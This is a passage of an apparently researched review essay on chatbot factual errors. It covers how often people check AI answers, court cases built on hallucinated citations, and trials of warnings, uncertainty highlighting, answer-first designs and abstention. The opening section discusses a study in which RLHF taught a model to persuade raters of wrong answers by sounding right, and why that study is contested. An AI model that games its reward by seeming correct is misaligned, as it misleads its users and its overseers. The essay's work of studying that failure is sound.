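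Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general ratings, but with the full stories and a newer model, and they had the model reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so some of the original result may have depended on the older model.

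*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend their set-up. They say that cutting long texts is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They withheld the story from the reward model because human raters don't have time to check long documents. The point about raters is reasonable, but a developer who wanted correct answers would surely show the model the text it was answering questions about. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that RLHF usually makes models more misleading.

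The original study is better evidence about readers than about why the model became persuasive. The coding errors affect the explanation for the model's persuasiveness, but people still accepted many more wrong answers to the same questions once the arguments had improved. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so they can't say whether the 28% of answers their model still got wrong had become more or less convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. Its training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect in programming.

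The flawed set-up also resembles a situation that probably arises with single-answer questions. If a model never learned when a small museum opened, and its raters don't look up the date, it can get a better rating only by sounding right, unless the raters give credit for "I don't know".

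## What surveys, usage records and court cases show about checking

About half of US adults use chatbots, and most of those users look things up with them. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 49% said they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Of these users, 86%, or 42% of all adults, said they used one "to search for information". Fewer used one for medical advice (42% of users) or news (27%). Sixty percent of all adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

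These figures show how many people could run into a wrong date, but not how many dates they look up. Searching for information includes questions such as which laptop to buy, and someone who did it once counts as much as someone who does it hourly. The wording of the question also affects the results. Florida Politics' *How U.S. adults are using AI according to AP-NORC polling* reports that in another poll 60% of adults used AI to find information at least some of the time. That question was about AI in general, so the 60% probably includes people who read AI search summaries but never open a chatbot.

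### Trust in the answers

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026 on how confident they were that information from AI was "reliable and factual". Only 9% were extremely or very confident, 41% were somewhat confident, and 49% were not very or not at all confident, down from 64% two years earlier. The margin of error is about four points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall in distrust.

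Together, the two surveys suggest that at least a third of adults look things up with a tool they don't strongly trust. That can be reasonable, since a quick answer that is probably right is good enough to settle an argument about a film.

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The figures come from a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. A single survey can't show whether people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them or whether using them builds trust. The second possibility would be a worry if users miss most of the errors, because chatbots would then seem more accurate to them than they are.

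Only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it was difficult. Yet 35% said it was easy to use AI to get reliable information in daily life. So at least 15% of adults find it easy to get reliable information from AI but don't find it easy to verify that information, and it is hard to see how they know it's reliable.

### What people say about checking

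There is much less evidence on how often people say they check. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release in the National Law Review, reports that 17% say they consistently check AI answers and 46% of AI users say they manually check the sources that AI tools provide. These figures are only a rough guide, because a press release deserves less weight than the Pew and AP-NORC surveys.

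The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Roughly four in ten of those who used chatbots for news said always or often. That was 4% of all respondents, since only 9% used chatbots for news. Those who clicked through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. The institute warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible.

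Checking a fact can also lead readers to more AI text. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to find out whether news about the midterm elections is true, 37% chose an internet search and 4% a chatbot. But Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found that about 42% of the Google searches they observed in early 2026 triggered an AI Overview, an AI-written answer at the top of the page. Someone who uses Google to check a date from a chatbot may read a second AI answer, perhaps based on the same faulty page as the first.

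### What people click on

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports what 900 US adults did immediately after seeing a page of Google results, based on recordings of their web browsing in March 2025.

| Next step | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Opened a search result | 8% | 15% |
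| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% is probably too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have changed some links by then. They also counted only the first three sources in each overview and only the next page a person visited. Agarwal and Sen, who recorded clicks directly, found 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search with an overview, nearly five times as many as we would expect from the 8% in the table. Their participants were active desktop users, which may explain part of that gap. If the 1% is too low by the same factor, people still opened a cited source on only about one visit in 20.

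People check references somewhat more often in a test setting. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which participants clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and they were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

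The 46% of people who say they check sources could all be telling the truth, even though people opened a source in only about 1% of visits, because one figure is a share of people and the other a share of visits. If that 46% opened a source on one overview in 50 and everyone else never did, the overall rate would be about 1%. The click data are harder to reconcile with the answers of people who say they "always or often" click through from chatbots. However, those people are a small group of keen news readers using a different product, and neither study compared people's answers with their own clicks.

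Click data also excludes checks made without clicking, such as comparing the answer with snippets further down the page, asking a colleague or looking in a book. And not every click is a check, since the most common reason chatbot news users gave for clicking through was to get more detail.

Agarwal and Sen's study is the best evidence that Google's AI Overviews themselves change behaviour, because it was a randomized experiment. They had 1,065 people install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension silently removed the overviews for one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that would have triggered an overview, this group clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.38 for people who saw Google as usual, so the overviews cut clicks by 38%. People who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

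Someone who opens two websites may notice that they give different dates, and the overviews remove some of these chances to catch an error. The experiment measured clicks and satisfaction but not whether people ended up with the right answer, so it is unknown how many more errors they miss as a result. The group without overviews also had no AI answer to check, so their extra clicks were ordinary research rather than verification.

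### The court filings database

Courts are unusual because the opposing side has a strong reason to check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of legal decisions about AI-invented material in court documents. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Some of that growth must come from better searching, since the database was only about a month old at the first count and Charlotin now uses referrals and automated extraction.

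Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says it doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It misses fake citations that nobody noticed, as well as those that an opponent spotted but the judge never mentioned.

The database also doesn't count filings in which AI caused no trouble. Its 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of the total if lawyers and litigants had used AI in 100,000 filings, but 0.2% if they had used it in a million. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The barrister Matthew Lee, who tracks British cases, still considers the problem significant and had expected better technology to have mostly solved it by now. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how many filings used AI, which the databases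 don't record.

The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But the latest figures may still rise. Vaquill (2026) recorded a total of 2,184 on 10 October, and the database grew by 150 in the next six weeks. That is more than the fourth-quarter count so far, so some of the additions were probably older cases.

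Errors may also be shifting toward types that fewer people check for. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reports that invented citations were the most common type up to December 2025, but that false quotations and misdescribed precedents were also frequent. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read the judgment to expose a false description of a real one.

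Most of the people in Charlotin's database were representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected British entries, of which it classifies 64% as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group errs more often. That would require knowing how many people in each group used AI.

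### A prosecutor's invented precedent

One recent English case of a nonexistent citation involved a professional, a second reviewer and a rule that should have prevented the error. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had decided to charge a boy over something he allegedly did at the age of 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written reasons referred three times to the nonexistent *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529.

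The citation follows the standard form for a decision of the Court of Appeal's Criminal Division, but no such decision exists. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI.

Searching a law database for the reference would have shown in about a minute that *R v J* didn't exist. Nobody seems to have done that before the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The false case stayed in the record until October, when the CPS disclosed it and the boy's lawyers discovered the error.

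The prosecutor then said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. The CPS already required a person to check any AI output, and afterwards it reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

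The judges in this case didn't let the error decide the result, and other judges have done the same. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a US judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. An otherwise sound argument can therefore contain a false citation, which is one reason a reader who agrees with the argument may not look up the citation.

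### False statements about real things

Even a direct warning may not lead to a proper check. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and legal propositions. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer responsible admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so a reader who only confirmed that they existed would have missed the errors.

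Something similar happens in news articles. In June 2026 Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, within two months. None of the five exists. One was quoted in an article about police cameras, a subject the EFF might well comment on. Richman blames AI, though fake names alone aren't proof of that.

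The EFF could spot the fakes because it knows who works there. Other readers would have had to look up each name on its website, and a plausible name beside a familiar organization gives them little reason to check.

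## Trials of ways to help readers and models

The most useful trials of a remedy count both the wrong answers people still accept and the right answers they now reject, because a reader could avoid every chatbot error by rejecting every answer.

### General warnings

ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for a different diagnosis. Those who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

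The title overstates the evidence. The students mostly ignored ChatGPT in both groups, so the notice had little to prevent. The margin of error is also so wide that the notice could have halved or doubled the rate of changes. Because the researchers had made each case fit both diagnoses, following ChatGPT wasn't necessarily a mistake.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) put the same notice after a misleading ChatGPT article that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The notice had no detectable effect on readers' trust in AI or on how much the article persuaded them.

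Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that, of the remedies they cover, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report one of the better results in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 US adults two hard logic questions and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. One group got the plain advice, and each of the others got it with one of three changes. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

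| | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder improved both figures, and only it significantly improved people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad. It did not significantly improve that ability on the jars. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

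A warning that stated the AI's error rate did better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students sorted images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested a label for each of 60 images and was wrong on ten. Students misjudged 13% of those ten images if they had read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and 29% if they had read nothing about its accuracy. The warning didn't make students reject correct suggestions. The difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the ten images, after the unwarned students had come to rely on the AI more. In a later experiment, people with AI help and a warning still made more errors than people without AI help.

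Those students could see the right answer by looking at the image again, and people can reread a logic question, but rereading a wrong date doesn't show that it is wrong. Warnings may therefore work mainly when readers already have what they need to check an answer, which would explain why the notice had no effect on readers of an article on economics.

Chatbots now rarely warn users that they are not medical professionals. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate varied widely by topic, from 81% of answers on mental health to 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines. The study didn't count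 advice to see a doctor, which the newer models may still have given. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win users' trust. General warnings achieve little, so the loss of these disclaimers probably matters less than the inaccuracy of the answers.

### Teaching people about chatbots

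In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. A control group saw neither before answering. The analysis covered 592 people, who rated their willingness to ask various questions from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

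| | Higher-risk questions | Lower-risk questions | Trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 2.42 | 3.94 | 2.58 |
| Images | 2.69 | 3.90 | 2.84 |
| Neither | 3.12 | 3.89 | 3.17 |

The higher-risk questions included whether to see a doctor about a symptom, and the lower-risk ones included what a blood test measures. The education therefore made people more selective about what they would ask, but it left them as willing as before to ask questions with one correct answer. The trial measured intentions, so it can't show whether the education would help anyone notice an error in ChatGPT's reply.

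Spearing and colleagues measured the effect of false claims in a misleading article. Before reading it, some people read a passage explaining that AI systems can be biased and make things up, a technique researchers call inoculation. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, inoculation lowered trust in AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. This was true even in the second experiment, where the passage included a warning about invented experts and statistics, and the article used both.

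A 77-word correction after the article, stating that its evidence was largely incorrect, did reduce its influence. When readers received both the inoculation and the correction, the article had no detectable influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that inoculated readers distrusted the source but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. A correction supplies that knowledge, but someone must first know which claims are false, and normally nobody has checked a chatbot's new answer. The experiments also measured agreement with opinions about taxes and the economy, so they are only indirect evidence about dates and names.

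Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports a more encouraging result, that brief education about AI lowers the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. At 0.43, a randomly chosen person who had the education would find a false claim less credible than one who hadn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the education had no effect. This helps only if true claims lose less credibility than false ones. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people rate both true and false ones as less accurate.

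More specific lessons look promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A similar lesson for factual questions might teach readers that exact figures and little-known facts are most likely to be wrong.

### Marking the doubtful claim

A signal attached to one claim shows the reader which claim to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* by asking participants which of two cars has more cargo space for its length, a question with a checkable answer.

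In their first experiment, 90 people compared cars using either a search tool based on GPT-3.5 or an ordinary search engine. People using the GPT-3.5 tool took about 1.6 minutes per comparison instead of 3.4, and were about as accurate on routine comparisons. In the last comparison, the model tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

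In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw figures highlighted in red if the model gave them a probability of 50% or less, and another also saw the more probable figures in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The highlighting worked by getting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up query after a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the previous comparison, where the answers were right, 5 of 24 people with highlighting did so, so the extra checking came mostly after wrong answers.

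But the researchers had made sure that asking again would work, by giving the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult comparison. In ordinary use, a model might repeat its error. The experiment is good evidence that highlighting prompts people to check, but it doesn't show that they should check by asking the same model.

The wrong figures in that task also had high model uncertainty. Ordinary signals are less accurate. Suppose an answer contains 100 figures, ten of them wrong, and a signal marks six of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. A reader who looks up all 24 marked figures cuts the errors from ten to four without checking all 100. But three quarters of the figures they look up are right, and the four remaining errors look safe because they are unmarked.

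Highlighting did less well in Bo and colleagues' trial, where people resisted more wrong advice but also seemed to use less of the good advice. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. One likely reason is that the model's probabilities apply to individual words. An uncertain word in a measurement is the claim itself, but in a paragraph of reasoning it may just be one of several equally good ways to phrase something.

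Blanchard and colleagues report that in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both a chatbot's right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to a page that plainly states a date meets that condition, but only for the few readers who open it.

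### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such steps, known as cognitive forcing, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses interrupt snap judgements.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked trainee teachers in China to read 12 classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their choices, while another saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations were wrong, according to a panel of experts.

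| | Correct after wrong advice | Correct after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answered first | 53.5% | 65.2% |
| Saw the advice first | 37.3% | 66.2% |

Answering first also cut the share of wrong recommendations that people copied in full, from 47% to 26%. The main analysis included 218 of the 240 trainees, 70 of whom had worked without AI.

Answering first raised accuracy by 16 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by one point when the advice was right. At those rates, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. That threshold is rough, because the true loss could be zero or considerably larger than one point. Still, a step that greatly improves accuracy in a trial where half the advice is wrong might achieve little with a chatbot that is usually right.

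Bo and colleagues found a larger drawback. Their trial didn't test the effect of answering first, because everyone did so, but their implied answers also left people some of the work. On the jars, the advice left out the final calculation. The share of people who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who ignored helpful advice also rose, from 9% to 33%. Any move toward the advice counted as using it. Relative to the time they had taken over their first answer, people spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on the plain version.

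People also tend to dislike such steps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing people to think reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people preferred the designs that helped them less. The forcing steps mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgements.

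Asking readers to answer before they see the chatbot's answer is harder to apply to single-answer questions. A trainee teacher can reason about a classroom, but someone who has no idea when a museum opened can only guess. Bo and colleagues left out factual questions for this reason. Answering first might still help with half-remembered facts, because readers whose memory conflicts with the chatbot's answer would have a reason to look the fact up. A gentler version is to ask readers questions about an answer they have already seen. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an answer helped them recognize flawed claims.

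### Models that abstain or express doubt

The remedies described so far leave the wrong answer on the screen. Abstaining removes wrong answers, but usually some correct ones too. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that makes a model abstain when two answers disagree. The published scores imply these changes in wrong and correct answers per 100 SimpleQA questions.

| | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Definite answers that were correct, before and after |
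|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 72%, 87% |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 53%, 75% |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 51%, 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 55%, 63% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one it withheld, and Gemini avoided about two. Gemini was the most accurate model without the safeguard, so more of the answers it withheld were probably right. The safeguard also needs at least two answers to every question, which adds cost and delay.

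Telling a model to abstain takes fewer resources than the safeguard but is less dependable. Stating a penalty for errors helped Grok 4 about as much as the safeguard did, but it helped GPT-5 little more than half as much. In AA-Omniscience, which told models to abstain but stated no penalty, nearly all models still attempted most of the questions.

Developers can build in the same preference by also penalizing wrong answers during training. If the penalty is too high, the model may learn to decline questions it could have answered correctly.

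Rewarding models for abstaining may reduce their accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong far less often than o4-mini and was only slightly less accurate. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A proper trial would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one would be rewarded for abstaining. Among current models, the loss of accuracy looks much larger. Gemini 4 Carbon abstains more often than Claude Fable 5.2, and it gives up more correct answers than it avoids wrong ones.

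A model can also include a statement of doubt with its answer. Readers then keep the correct answers that abstention would have removed, but have to decide which answers to check. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced people's reliance on a model's answers. That is useful if the doubt is attached mainly to wrong answers, since doubt attached to every answer would be another general warning. Wording matched to the model's internal confidence did seem to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

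### Checking one answer

Suppose someone is captioning a photograph of Bob Marley's museum with its location and opening date. A chatbot gives a reply containing five claims: Marley died in 1981, and his former home in Kingston is now a museum, which opened on 11 May 1987.

| Claim | Needed for the caption? | Widely recorded? | Look it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marley died in 1981 | No | Yes | No |
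| The museum is his former home | No | Yes | No |
| It is in Kingston | Yes | Yes | No |
| It opened on 11 May | Yes | No | Yes |
| It opened in 1987 | Yes | No | Yes |

The two claims to look up are important and obscure. If each of the other three is 99% likely to be right, there is about a 3% chance that at least one is wrong. Of those three, only an error in the claim about Kingston would spoil the caption.

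The next step is to find a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot. An AI Overview is a poor choice because it may draw on the same pages. Wikipedia's article gave both 1986 and 1987, which was a good reason to keep looking. The Daily Gleaner reported the opening the day after it happened, in May 1986, which confirms the day and corrects the year.

Asking the chatbot again is quicker than looking the answer up, but it is a much weaker check. When GPT-5 gave the same answer twice in the safeguard experiment, that answer was still wrong a quarter of the time. Those questions were hard, but everyday questions, such as when a small museum opened, can be hard too. People may give repetition too much weight, and some participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* said that seeing ChatGPT repeat an answer had made them more confident. A changed answer is a more useful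 warning. When one participant asked about Tesla's first car, ChatGPT gave 2008 and later 2006, so at least one of those years had to be wrong. Challenging the chatbot to defend its answer doesn't replace a lookup either, since some of Liu and colleagues' participants raised a correct doubt but were persuaded by the chatbot's reply to drop it.

None of these trials tested the whole routine. The evidence for choosing obscure claims comes from tests of models. In the closest trial with readers, descriptions of an AI's weak points helped people find its errors. The best evidence for the lookup is the Toyota comparison, in which people using ordinary search did far better than those using the language model. But the people who searched did so instead of asking the model. Someone who has already read an answer such as "1987" may search less carefully or stop at the first page that agrees.
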